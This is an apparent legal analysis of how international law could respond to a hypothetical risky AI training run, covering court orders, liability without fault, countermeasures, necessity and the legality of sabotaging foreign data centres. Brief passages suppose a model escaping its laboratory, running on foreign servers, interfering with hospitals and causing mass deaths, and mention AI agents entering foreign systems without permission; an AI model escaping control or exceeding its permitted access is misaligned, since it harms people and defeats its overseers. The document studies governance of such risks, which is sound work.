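| Ireland against the United Kingdom, 2001 | Radioactive pollution of the Irish Sea | About 3 weeks | No suspension, but both must cooperate and exchange information |
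| Argentina against Uruguay, 2006 | River pollution from pulp mills | 10 weeks | Refused |
| Uruguay against Argentina, 2007 | Losses from blockades of roads and bridges | About 8 weeks | Refused |

*Nuclear Tests* is the most encouraging case for State B. France insisted that the fallout was too slight to be dangerous. The Court did not decide whether that was true. It granted the order, by eight votes to six, because the information before it did not exclude the possibility that the fallout would cause Australia irreparable damage. State B could easily meet that standard, but the Court has since adopted stricter tests. Fallout had also already reached Australia, so the dispute was about how harmful it was, whereas nothing has yet left State A's laboratory.

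In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina asked the Court to suspend the construction of both mills. The Court refused in July 2006 because construction alone did not threaten irreparable damage, and neither mill would be operating for at least a year. Uruguay's request a few months later concerned Argentine protesters blocking routes between the two countries. The Court refused that too, because construction of the Botnia mill had continued despite the blockades. In both decisions, the Court found that the applicant had not produced evidence of a particular danger that would arise before judgment.

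Ireland's case concerned the MOX plant at Sellafield, on England's Irish Sea coast, which was about to start making nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the plant from opening, complaining that Britain's assessment was inadequate and that Britain had failed to cooperate. The tribunal did not think the situation urgent enough to do so, since another tribunal would soon take over the case, and it noted Britain's assurance that the plant would bring no extra nuclear shipments by sea for the time being. But it held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to cooperate, and ordered them to consult at once, exchange information about risks and devise ways to prevent pollution.

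That order may be the most useful model for State B, because the tribunal made the two governments talk without having to find that an accident was likely or that the British assessment was bad.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

People have already asked courts to stop a scientific project that they said might destroy the world. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it started in September 2008, a few critics claimed that it might create a tiny black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. CERN, the European organisation that runs it, had published safety reviews that found no danger. The reviews cited the similar collisions that cosmic rays have been causing in nature for billions of years.

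In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American contribution, $531 million of a total cost of several billion, did not make the collider a major federal project under US environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat of harm, and because a ruling against the American government would not have stopped a machine in Europe.

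Opponents also failed in Europe. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request within days. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by a German citizen who wanted her government to act against the experiments. The court said that even though the alleged damage extended to the destruction of the Earth, she still had to explain at least a conceivable way the experiments could cause it, and that a general distrust of established physics was not enough.

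State A would cite that decision, and it would be right that an enormous imagined harm can't replace evidence. But State B has evidence that the collider's opponents lacked, because the people training the model have concluded that it might cause deaths abroad, while the people who built the collider had concluded that it was safe. Experts also disagree about loss of control, and AI agents have already entered foreign systems without permission. As a government relying on duties between states, State B would also avoid most of the difficulty that private citizens have in showing a personal injury.

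The collider cases still show how judges may react to a small chance of catastrophe. None of the courts held a trial on the physics, and several dismissed the case because of who was suing, who was being sued or how little the plaintiffs had explained. A court unsure about the science of AI could likewise dismiss State B's application if it leaves any procedural gap.

### State B's application

Suppose that both states have accepted the International Court's jurisdiction without conditions that would obstruct the case, and that State B applies in week six. If the Court takes between 18 days, as it did for Ukraine, and ten weeks, as it did for Argentina, its order will come between about week nine and week 16 of a training run that ends in week 22.

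The plausibility test helps State B a great deal, because at this stage it needs only a plausible argument that the no-harm principle covers AI, not proof. The reasoning in the climate opinion and the ordinary meaning of "physical consequences" should be enough for that. State B should rely on its rights to an assessment and to consultation as well as its right not to suffer harm. It would then meet the link test easily, because an order to assess the danger or share the results would protect those rights directly.

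Mass deaths are clearly irreparable, but the states would dispute whether a 1% chance of them is a "real and imminent risk". The Court has never set a percentage. It has said that urgency exists when the harmful acts can "occur at any moment" before its final decision, and here the whole run will be over before then. State A would answer that the harm will most probably not occur, and that the dangerous stage may still be weeks away, just as the mills were not yet operating in 2006. State B should therefore find out when the model will first practise tasks with tools, and time its request accordingly.

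The complaining state can also argue for urgency on the basis of its procedural rights. In 2006 the International Court of Justice told Argentina that it could still protect Argentina's rights in the final judgment, when the mill would still be standing. But a right to be consulted before a training run has little value once the run is over.

State B is least likely to get an order for a complete halt, because the judges would be stopping an expensive project that will probably do no harm. State B would be wise to ask for less drastic measures too. The Court could order State A to carry out an assessment, share the safety results with State B in confidence, and keep the model off outside networks until experts have checked it. A good precedent for using experts is the 2003 order in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required Malaysia and Singapore to set up an independent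 group to study the effects of Singapore's land reclamation. The group's report helped them settle the case.

State A could avoid an order by making a formal promise. In 2009 the International Court refused Belgium's request for measures to keep Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, in Senegal for trial, because Senegal had assured the judges that it would not let him leave. If State A's lawyers promised in court that the model would stay isolated, State B might lose its application and still get much of what it wanted. State B would have to decide whether it could check that State A was keeping the promise.

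State A might also ignore the International Court of Justice. France did not take part in *Nuclear Tests*, went on testing in the atmosphere in 1973 and 1974, and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Court ended the case in December 1974 without ruling on the law, after France had announced that it would test only underground. In 1993 the Court ordered Yugoslavia (later Serbia) to do everything in its power to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The Srebrenica massacre followed in July 1995, and the Court found only in 2007 that Serbia had broken the order.

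## Must the host state pay for harm even if it was careful?

Suppose that State A does everything State B could reasonably ask. It assesses the danger, consults State B, licenses the run in stages and inspects the laboratory every week. These measures lower the risk but do not remove it, and in week 20 the laboratory loses control of its model and 200,000 people in State B die.

Under general international law, State A probably would not have to pay, even though the activity was ultrahazardous. State B would normally have to show that State A lacked due diligence, and in this version of the case it can't. Many readers, especially American lawyers, would expect State A to pay because US law imposes strict liability, or liability without fault, for ultrahazardous activities.

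### Why international law normally requires fault

C. Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer at the International Labour Organization, argued in his 1966 Hague lectures on ultra-hazardous activities for a stricter rule, under which liability follows from the harm itself, whether or not anyone was at fault. He was thinking of fields such as nuclear energy and spaceflight, where accidents are unlikely but could be so destructive that the ordinary rules would leave victims in great hardship. His argument suits AI well, because a foreign victim can rarely find out what went wrong inside a laboratory, and may discover that nobody did anything wrong.

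States have since accepted strict liability in treaties on particular dangers, but not as a general rule. Julio Barbosa tried to include it in the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities. Pemmaraju recounts that Barbosa first proposed making the host state strictly liable, and that opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s, Barbosa had changed his proposal so that the host state would be liable for failing to take due care and the operator would be liable without fault.

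The question is still open to argument. In *Who Pays?*, Suttenberg (2016) argues that a state should be strictly liable when a private nuclear plant on its territory contaminates a neighbour, but he expects other states to dispute this fiercely. The older cases give his view little support, because Canada had already agreed to pay for the damage from the Trail smelter, and Albania was responsible for the Corfu Channel explosions because it knew about the mines. In 1988 the legal scholar Gunther Handl concluded that state practice did not support a customary rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

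The environmental lawyer Alan Boyle reads the *Pulp Mills* judgment as settling that a careful state does not have to pay, because the International Court rejected Argentina's claim that Uruguay had to guarantee a result. Suttenberg replies that the Court was interpreting the words of one treaty, and that the judges also asked whether the mill had actually harmed the river, which would have been unnecessary if only Uruguay's care mattered. His first point is fair, but the second is weaker because courts often give more than one reason for rejecting a claim. In its 2025 climate opinion, which came too late for Suttenberg's article, the Court also judged states' conduct by due diligence.

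State B could also rely on general principles of law, which can bind states. Handl suggested that strict liability might be one because most national legal systems have it. But those systems usually make the operator pay, so the principle would support a claim against the laboratory much better than one against State A, which only licensed the run.

### A satellite falls on Canada

The clearest exception is the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth. A state counts as a launching state if the object is launched from its territory, even if a company owns the rocket. A similar treaty for AI would make the host state liable without proof of fault, which is what State B wants.

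The best-known claim under the convention followed the break-up of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. It scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some of the fragments were radioactive enough to kill. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces Canada's claim and the agreement that ended the dispute:

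| Item | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Canada's total spending on the search and clean-up | 13,970,143.66 |
| Amount Canada claimed | 6,041,174.70 |
| Amount the Soviet Union paid | 3,000,000.00 |

Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent because it left out costs it would have had anyway, such as the regular pay of the people involved.

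Soviet officials told Canada that they had designed the reactor to be destroyed completely on re-entry. Under Article II, Canada only had to show that the debris was Soviet and had caused damage, so the design was no defence, though it might have been a good one in a dispute about due diligence. American officials took the same view of their own duties in 1979, before the space station Skylab fell to Earth. NASA's general counsel said that a claimant would only have to prove that Skylab had caused the damage.

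Canada also argued more broadly that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for fields with a high degree of risk. State B could quote this argument word for word. But the Soviet Union never accepted it, and the settlement did not expressly admit any legal liability. Canada also had a treaty that both countries had joined. The case is therefore weak evidence of a rule for activities that no treaty covers. Even with a treaty, Canada waited more than three years and received half of what it claimed.

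### Nuclear power: the operator pays, up to a limit

Governments chose a different arrangement for civil nuclear power, set out mainly in the 1960 Paris Convention, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the 1963 Vienna Convention, which any state may join. Both make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to it, so victims don't have to work out which supplier or engineer was to blame. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

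In return, operators may get a limit on what they owe. The Vienna Convention originally let a state set this as low as $5 million. The modern Paris system, with a supplementary convention signed in Brussels, is much more generous. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes three layers of money:

1. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million.
2. The host state provides at least another €500 million.
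3. The member states together provide at least another €300 million.

A careful host state may therefore have to pay, but only because it agreed to, and its share is limited. The total of €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of the losses from a major disaster. Belarus alone has estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years.

Suttenberg finds the nuclear treaties workable for cross-border damage of up to about $1 billion, and increasingly unworkable above that. He imagines a nuclear accident in France that contaminates Germany's Black Forest and uses up the operator's money. Germany could then pay for the rest of the clean-up itself or sue France, which would mean years of litigation over whether France is liable only if it was at fault.

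### Why did nobody sue over Chernobyl?

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 should have tested this question. Radioactive fallout reached much of Europe, and governments banned the sale of contaminated food and compensated their farmers. Some reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but no state appears to have brought a formal claim.

A few weeks after the Chernobyl accident, experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought it differed enough from the *Corfu Channel*, *Trail Smelter* and Cosmos 954 precedents to make recovering damages unlikely, although Moscow might offer money to improve its image. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the nuclear liability treaties, and no foreign government could take it to the International Court without its consent. Governments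 with their own reactors may also have been reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them.

Chernobyl shows mainly that an injured state may decide a claim is not worth making, even when the harm is serious and its origin is obvious. The states harmed in 1986 had a strong case based on fault, since the Soviet Union ran the plant itself and was slow to warn its neighbours, but they did not bring it. Their failure to bring a strict liability claim therefore doesn't show that they rejected that standard.

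Governments negotiated new treaties instead. Two conventions of 1986 covered early warning and emergency assistance, and a 1988 protocol linked the previously separate Paris and Vienna systems. In 1997 states revised the Vienna Convention and adopted a new convention on supplementary compensation. Supporters of these reforms could point to an actual disaster, while State B would be asking governments to agree on compensation for AI before one happens.

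### The Commission's 2006 principles

The International Law Commission returned to compensation after finishing the prevention articles. Its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) start from State A's situation, in which a government has met its duties of prevention but people abroad suffer serious harm anyway. The principles are meant to ensure that innocent victims get prompt and adequate compensation and do not have to bear the loss themselves.

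The operator is mainly liable, without proof of fault, although its liability may be limited. The Commission found that states had accepted liability themselves essentially only for activities in outer space. It wanted to spread losses among several parties, including the state where appropriate, but did not set the state's share. It also encouraged treaties on particular dangers, with industry or government funds to help pay when an operator's money runs out.

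The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident occurs. State A's laboratory should count as the operator even if it argues that it had lost control of its model by then, because the activity is the training run, which it still commanded.

State B can't treat the principles as binding, because the International Law Commission deliberately wrote them as a non-binding declaration and took no position on which parts were already customary law. They also have the same scope as the prevention articles, so State B would have to argue again that deaths caused by software are "physical consequences". They are mainly useful as a draft for a treaty, or for a law that State A could pass by itself.

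### Could these schemes work for AI?

In the United States, some lawyers want strict liability for AI companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has examined the modern American test for an "abnormally dangerous activity", the newer name for an ultrahazardous one. The activity must be out of the ordinary, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training the most advanced models clearly meets the first part of the test, because so few organisations have the computing power. He also thinks the evidence supports the second part, but admits that treating a software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". State A's laboratory would be a good test case if its 1% estimate already takes its safeguards into account.

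Porcaro defends strict liability on more practical grounds. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes every few months, while under strict liability they only have to decide what caused the harm. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss, and that state legislatures could adopt such a rule without waiting for the courts.

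This would spare State B one of its hardest problems, proving carelessness without agreed standards of care. But both proposals concern what companies owe under American tort law, and neither would make the United States liable to another country. Victims in State B would benefit only if State A adopted a similar rule and its courts accepted foreign claims, or if State B's own courts ruled for them and could seize some of the laboratory's assets.

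Tran considers several models for international liability, including nuclear liability and the no-fault compensation schemes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries. She finds liability harder to assign for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor has one operator, while an AI product may involve a laboratory, a cloud provider and a small company that adapted the model for its customers. Making the small company pay would be pointless if it has no money. The problem is less severe for the training run, because the laboratory has not yet released the model and is the obvious party to hold liable.

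Tran also warns that public guarantees could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits, and that rivalry between the United States and China would make a global agreement hard to reach. She therefore doesn't propose a specific scheme.

### What if the harm is too large to pay for?

All these schemes would fall short if an accident killed 200,000 people. Money can help the survivors but can't restore the dead, and the company would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone. Tran says the worst AI harms would exceed the capacity of any single state. Porcaro concedes that his proposal does not answer fears about human extinction.

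Liability could still be useful earlier, by making people more careful. Its effect depends on how much the liable party could actually lose. As a rough illustration, suppose that compensation for the accident would come to $200 billion, or $1 million per death, and that a $500 million safeguard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by $1 billion, so it is well worth buying. But whoever decides whether to buy it may see a much smaller benefit:

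| Who is liable | Most it could pay | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $500 million to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a nuclear-style limit | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | No |
| Laboratory with no limit | $20 billion, all its assets | $100 million | No |
| State A, if it could pay in full | $200 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

These figures leave out reputation, conscience and the staff's own wish to stay alive, all of which matter. They still show why it would be a mistake to copy the nuclear treaties with their limit on liability. They also support the best argument for making State A liable even when it was careful, which is that a government can pay more than a company and only the government can order the laboratory to buy the safeguard.

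If State A made insurance a condition of licensing a training run, an insurer would have to examine the laboratory's tests before training began, and could charge less for a safer design. If no insurer would cover the run at any price, State A would have important evidence about its risk. However, insurers have little experience of losses from AI accidents, and they do best with risks that are foreseeable and limited in size. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion has little reason to care whether an accident causes $2 billion or $200 billion in damage.

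Weil has proposed that American courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. If about 100 smaller accidents happened for every catastrophe, an extra $2 billion in damages for each accident would make a laboratory's expected liability include the full $200 billion for the catastrophe. But nobody knows the real ratio. An international court would also be unlikely to adopt his proposal, because the International Law Commission considered that compensation should not be punitive.

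State B could bring up compensation when it consults State A in the early weeks of the run. It could ask State A to make the laboratory carry insurance and to guarantee claims above the insured amount itself. Neither government would have to say who would be at fault. State A might accept this more readily than a suspension, particularly if it believes its own assurances that the run is safe. Its finance ministry would then have a reason to read the test results. But the guarantee would not excuse State A from taking precautions. According to the Commission's commentary, the host state keeps its own duties of prevention even when the operator has primary liability.

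## What may a threatened state do itself if the host state ignores its duties?

Suppose instead that State A orders no assessment, refuses to discuss the laboratory's tests and lets the run continue after State B objects in week three. If State A also has not accepted any court's jurisdiction, State B must decide what it can lawfully do by itself in the roughly four months that remain.

### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

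Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly to another state but breaks no obligation to it. The International Law Commission's examples include embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. State B needs no legal complaint to do any of these things, and its motive is irrelevant. It could expel diplomats, leave joint research programmes, refuse visas to the laboratory's staff or stop its companies from selling the laboratory chips.

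Governments already treat AI exports as a security matter. Kurosaki (2026) writes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that the Biden administration created the first American export control on advanced model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The United States rescinded the rule in May 2025.

A chip embargo would do little about the present training run, because the laboratory already has the chips. If companies in State B supply the laboratory with maintenance or rented computing, ending those services would work faster. State B could also block internet traffic from the data centre. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, lets a member suspend international communications if it notifies the others. But blocking is only a partial defence, because an escaped model might reach State B through a third country.

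An embargo is retorsion only if State B has not promised to keep trading. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans, but a state could invoke an exception to protect its essential security interests in an international emergency. If that exception didn't apply, State B would be breaking a treaty and would need a legal excuse.

Kurosaki calls retorsion lawful "but often inadequate". That seems right here, especially if State B is a small country that sells State A nothing important.

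### Countermeasures need a prior breach

Countermeasures go further, because State B would break its own obligations to State A. State B might freeze money belonging to State A's government, or suspend a treaty that gives State A's airlines landing rights. Chatham House (2024), a British policy institute, describes countermeasures as well established in customary law but subject to strict conditions.

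The main condition for countermeasures is that State A must already have broken international law. Corn and Jensen argue in their Lieber Institute article that a rival's AI development is usually neither force nor a prohibited intervention. If they are right, State B needs some other breach to respond to, and this is where the no-harm claim helps it most. Kurosaki describes the same difficulty for a state whose AI systems foreign hackers have entered. If that state cannot say which rule the hackers' government broke, it can't take countermeasures, and only retorsion and the plea of necessity remain.

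The no-harm claim supplies the missing breach, which is State A's own failure to assess the danger or regulate the laboratory.

State B would still be taking a legal risk. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril", so an honest mistake about the breach is no defence. If a court later decided that the no-harm duty does not cover AI, or that State A would breach it only once harm occurred, State B's countermeasures would be unlawful. State B should therefore base its countermeasures on State A's failure to carry out the assessment, which is the easiest breach to prove.

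To justify a countermeasure, State B needs a breach by State A that is still continuing, or at least one for which State A still owes reparation. In 2008 Greece objected to the admission to NATO of what is now North Macedonia, although it had agreed in 1995 not to do so, and it later argued that the objection was a countermeasure. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence in 2011 because it had found only one breach by Greece's neighbour, the use of a banned symbol, which had ended in 2004.

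### Notice, targets and limits

The responsibility articles in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation set out a procedure. State B would follow these steps:

1. It calls on State A to meet its obligations, for example by assessing the danger and sharing the results.
2. It notifies State A that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offers to negotiate.
3. It suspends one or more of its own obligations to State A.
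4. It resumes them as soon as State A complies.

State B may skip the second step for urgent countermeasures that it needs to preserve its rights. For instance, it might freeze State A's bank deposits before State A can move them. Article 52 makes no such exception to the first step. State B's objection in week three could count as the demand if State B stated clearly what State A had to do.

Countermeasures are meant to persuade State A to comply, not to punish it, so State B should choose reversible measures as far as possible. It could freeze deposits, for example, but probably not confiscate them. State B must suspend its countermeasures if State A stops its breach and the case is before a court that can bind both states. While the breach continues, State B can sue and keep its countermeasures in place.

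Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights or other peremptory norms, the rules from which states may never depart. State B also can't search State A's embassy for the test results, because diplomatic premises and archives remain inviolable. It must still follow any dispute-settlement procedure that applies between the two states. If both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), State B needs the organisation's authorisation before it can suspend trade obligations in response to a breach of WTO rules.

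State B may target only State A. If the laboratory trains part of its model in State C, State A's breach doesn't excuse State B for violating State C's rights. But a company in State C cannot complain about side effects, such as losing business because State B has suspended a trade agreement with State A, unless State B had promised State C otherwise.

The legal position is less clear when countermeasures affect the laboratory's investments in State B. The United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* collects decisions on the subject, including two on a Mexican tax that hurt American sweetener companies. Mexico called the tax a countermeasure against the United States. One tribunal accepted in 2007 that this could be a defence to the companies' claims if Mexico met all the conditions for countermeasures. Another held in 2008 that it could not,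 because the investors had rights of their own under the North American trade treaty. Mexico lost both cases. If an investment treaty protects the laboratory, State B would be safer suspending obligations that it owes only to State A's government.

### How strong may the response be?

Article 51 of the responsibility articles (not Article 51 of the Charter) requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* calls this an essential limit. The requirement is a problem for State B because nobody has been hurt, and State B has so far lost only its right to information and consultation.

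State B can point out that the same article also requires taking account of the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The *Air Services* arbitration of 1978 arose after France stopped an American airline from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles. The economic effects were not equal, but the tribunal did not find the response clearly disproportionate, partly because an important principle was at stake. State B could argue that a rule meant to prevent mass deaths also involves an important principle.

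A state with a just complaint is still limited in how it may respond. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Hungary had broken a 1977 treaty by abandoning its part of a joint dam system on the Danube. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water into its own canal. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a resource that belonged to both countries.

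State B has the best chance of satisfying this test if it suspends a related obligation, such as one under a treaty on scientific cooperation. It would be foolish for State B to copy the host state's breach exactly and stop assessing its own dangerous AI projects, because that would create a second danger and wrong every other state to which it owed the duty.

### Can other countries join in?

The climate opinion held that the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states. If the same is true of the duty not to expose others to dangerous AI, State C can demand that State A stop its breach. Whether State C can also take countermeasures is among the most disputed questions.

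In 2000 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted a rule that would have allowed states that were not individually injured to take countermeasures. A few influential governments objected strongly. Article 54 of the final text leaves the matter open by preserving State C's right to take "lawful measures" without defining them. In 2001 the Commission described the practice as "embryonic".

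State practice has grown. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves. Lawyers often explain the freeze as a third-party countermeasure, but governments have been much less willing to use that term. In 2023 position papers on cyberspace, Costa Rica, Denmark and Ireland each supported at least some collective countermeasures. Denmark's paper referred to cases where a victim state asks for help after the breach of a duty owed to all states, and it accepted that the law was not fully settled.

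If State B is a small country, suspending its treaties with State A may achieve very little unless larger countries do the same. State A might also argue that State B is not an injured state, because an escaped model could do damage anywhere and State B is no more exposed than anyone else. State B should answer that State A owed it a separate duty to notify and consult it, as a state likely to suffer harm. State B would also have a stronger case if it could show that the laboratory's testers found particular dangers to State B's hospitals or power grid.

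### Necessity, which requires no breach

If State B cannot prove a breach, or needs to act against a state that has done nothing wrong, it could plead necessity, which Article 25 of the responsibility articles allows in exceptional cases. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the situation, or if the obligation it is breaching excludes the plea.

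In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court accepted that necessity is part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea. Hungary had suspended work on the dams in 1989, fearing damage to wildlife and to the wells that supply Budapest with drinking water. The Court agreed that a healthy environment was an essential interest, but it found that the dangers were uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, such as treating the water. It also found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation, having agreed to speed up the work only three months before suspending it.

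State B could easily show that its people's lives are an essential interest and that mass death is a grave peril. The dispute would be over whether the peril is imminent, because a 1% chance is very far from certain. The Court said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but that "mere apprehension" of a possible one is not enough.

State B's best reply is that a peril is itself a kind of risk, as the Court acknowledged, and that the laboratory has measured this one. The Commission's commentary supports this reply a little, because the Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A court might therefore excuse a brief measure that harmed nobody, but it is unlikely to excuse anything drastic while talks, sanctions or an urgent court order could still work. The Commission would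 reject the plea even if those lawful alternatives were more expensive or less convenient.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on necessity must compensate the other state for its losses. But State B should expect to pay for any damage it did to a laboratory whose model might never have harmed anyone.

### Bombing a wrecked tanker

A striking example of a state acting alone against a foreign danger began on 18 March 1967, when the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, hit a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End while carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil (*International Maritime Conventions Volume III*). The captain had to reach his port in Wales before 11 that night or wait about a week for another high enough tide, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law*. The danger, like State B's, came from a private operator with a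 deadline.

The wreck lay outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to limit the spill failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. Britain stressed the extreme danger and said bombing had been a last resort, but it never offered a legal justification. The Commission nevertheless discusses the incident as an example of necessity.

State B's lawyers would like this precedent because Britain bombed foreign property and nobody objected, but State B's situation differs in two ways. Britain faced an obvious peril because oil was already pouring into the sea, while the laboratory's model is still under control. The wreck was also on the high seas, so Britain did not have to enter another country's territory, whereas the laboratory's data centre is in State A.

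The comparison fits much better once a model has escaped. Suppose copies of the model are running on servers in State C and interfering with hospitals in State B. State C has broken no rule, so State B cannot take countermeasures against it. If State C could not act in time, State B might plead necessity to justify disabling those copies remotely, provided doing so caused little other damage.

In 1969 governments adopted a treaty so that coastal states would not have to rely on a vague plea of necessity in the next oil spill. It lets a coastal state act on the high seas after a shipping accident if oil threatens its coast with grave and imminent danger. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's home state first, and it must keep its measures proportionate and pay for damage that goes beyond what was reasonably necessary. A similar treaty for escaped AI systems would give State B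 clearer authority than Article 25 does.

### Can necessity ever excuse force?

Most lawyers would say that necessity can't excuse the use of force. Under Article 26 of the articles on state responsibility, necessity and the other excuses don't cover the breach of a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is the standard example of such a norm. The UN Charter also has its own exceptions to the ban on force, and their limits would mean little if a state that failed the test for self-defence could plead necessity instead. Governments remember that in August 1914 Germany's chancellor said "necessity knows no law" to defend the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg.

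The opposing view is that some small cross-border operations fall well short of aggression. In 1980 an earlier version of the Commission's commentary gave several examples, including a limited incursion to remove a source of trouble that threatened to spread across the border. It did not decide whether necessity could excuse them. Völkerrechtsblog's *Revisiting the UK's 2011 Rescue of Nationals from Libya* argues that necessity may cover a brief entry into foreign territory to rescue people, because the violation is "temporary and constrained" and lives outweigh it. Belgium pleaded necessity, among other arguments, for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The Court never ruled on that plea because it found it had no jurisdiction.

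Lawyers usually cite the *Caroline* affair on self-defence, though the International Law Commission views it as a case of necessity. But it happened long before the UN Charter banned the use of force.

State B could use the narrower argument for a small operation that destroyed nothing. An air raid on a data centre, however, would probably kill people and would deliberately destroy valuable property in State A. Even if necessity excuses some force, it is hard to believe that it excuses this much to prevent a danger that will probably never materialise.

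### Britain was wronged, and still broke the law

In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice ruled on what Britain did after Albania wronged it. Three weeks after the explosions of October 1946, the British navy swept Albanian waters in the channel for mines, against Albania's express wishes, and cut 22 from their moorings.

Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before someone removed them, and that the sweep was an act of self-help. The Court rejected both arguments and held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. It described the supposed right to intervene as "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said that powerful states would be able to use this right most easily. The Court treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions, and its slow replies to British notes, as extenuating circumstances but not as a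 justification.

Albania received only the Court's declaration as a remedy, and it had to pay Britain compensation for the ships and the dead sailors. State B would have a much weaker case than Britain if it sent commandos to seize the laboratory's test results, though a government might conclude from Britain's mild treatment that breaking the law was worth it. Britain's sweep took place after 44 deaths, destroyed no Albanian property and made the channel safer for everyone. The International Law Commission also cites the judgment as authority against forcible countermeasures.

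### Would Mutual Assured AI Malfunction be legal?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its central proposed response "preventive sabotage". *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarises the possible responses as cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

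Countermeasures respond to a breach that has already happened, so a "preventive" countermeasure is legally problematic. A bid for dominance is not in itself a breach. If State A assessed its project properly, consulted its neighbours and supervised the laboratory well, the no-harm claim would give its rivals no basis for sabotage, even though State A might still become overwhelmingly powerful. The claim helps them only if State A is also dangerously careless in running the project.

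Cyber interference is the hardest response to classify, because governments disagree about when it breaks the law. Kurosaki sorts their positions into three camps. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to another country's systems violates its sovereignty. Most Western governments see a violation only if the access has some effect, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, although some operations would amount to a use of force or unlawful coercion.

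On the middle view, stopping a training run would usually cause a loss of functionality and so breach State A's sovereignty. State B would then need to justify it as a countermeasure. Chatham House notes that the usual conditions for countermeasures also apply in cyberspace. Covert sabotage is hard to fit within them, because it gives State A no notice and no clear idea of what it must do to end the pressure. Britain has said that it does not accept a duty to give notice in every case, since a warning could expose sensitive capabilities. But if State A thinks its computers have merely broken down, the sabotage can hardly persuade it to carry out an assessment.

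The table classifies the responses on the assumption that State A has breached a duty to assess the run but that nobody has yet suffered harm:

| Response | Does it break a rule? | Could State B justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending trade or cooperation | No, unless a treaty forbids it | It usually needs no justification |
| Entering the laboratory's network to spy | Governments disagree | Hard to call a countermeasure, since spying alone puts no pressure on State A |
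| Cyber interference that pauses the run | Yes, on most views | Perhaps, as a proportionate countermeasure |
| Cyber interference that destroys the model | Yes, on most views | Much harder, because the damage may be permanent |
| Cyber sabotage that causes serious physical damage | Yes, and probably a use of force | Only by self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
| Strikes on the data centre or its power supply | Yes, a use of force | Only by self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

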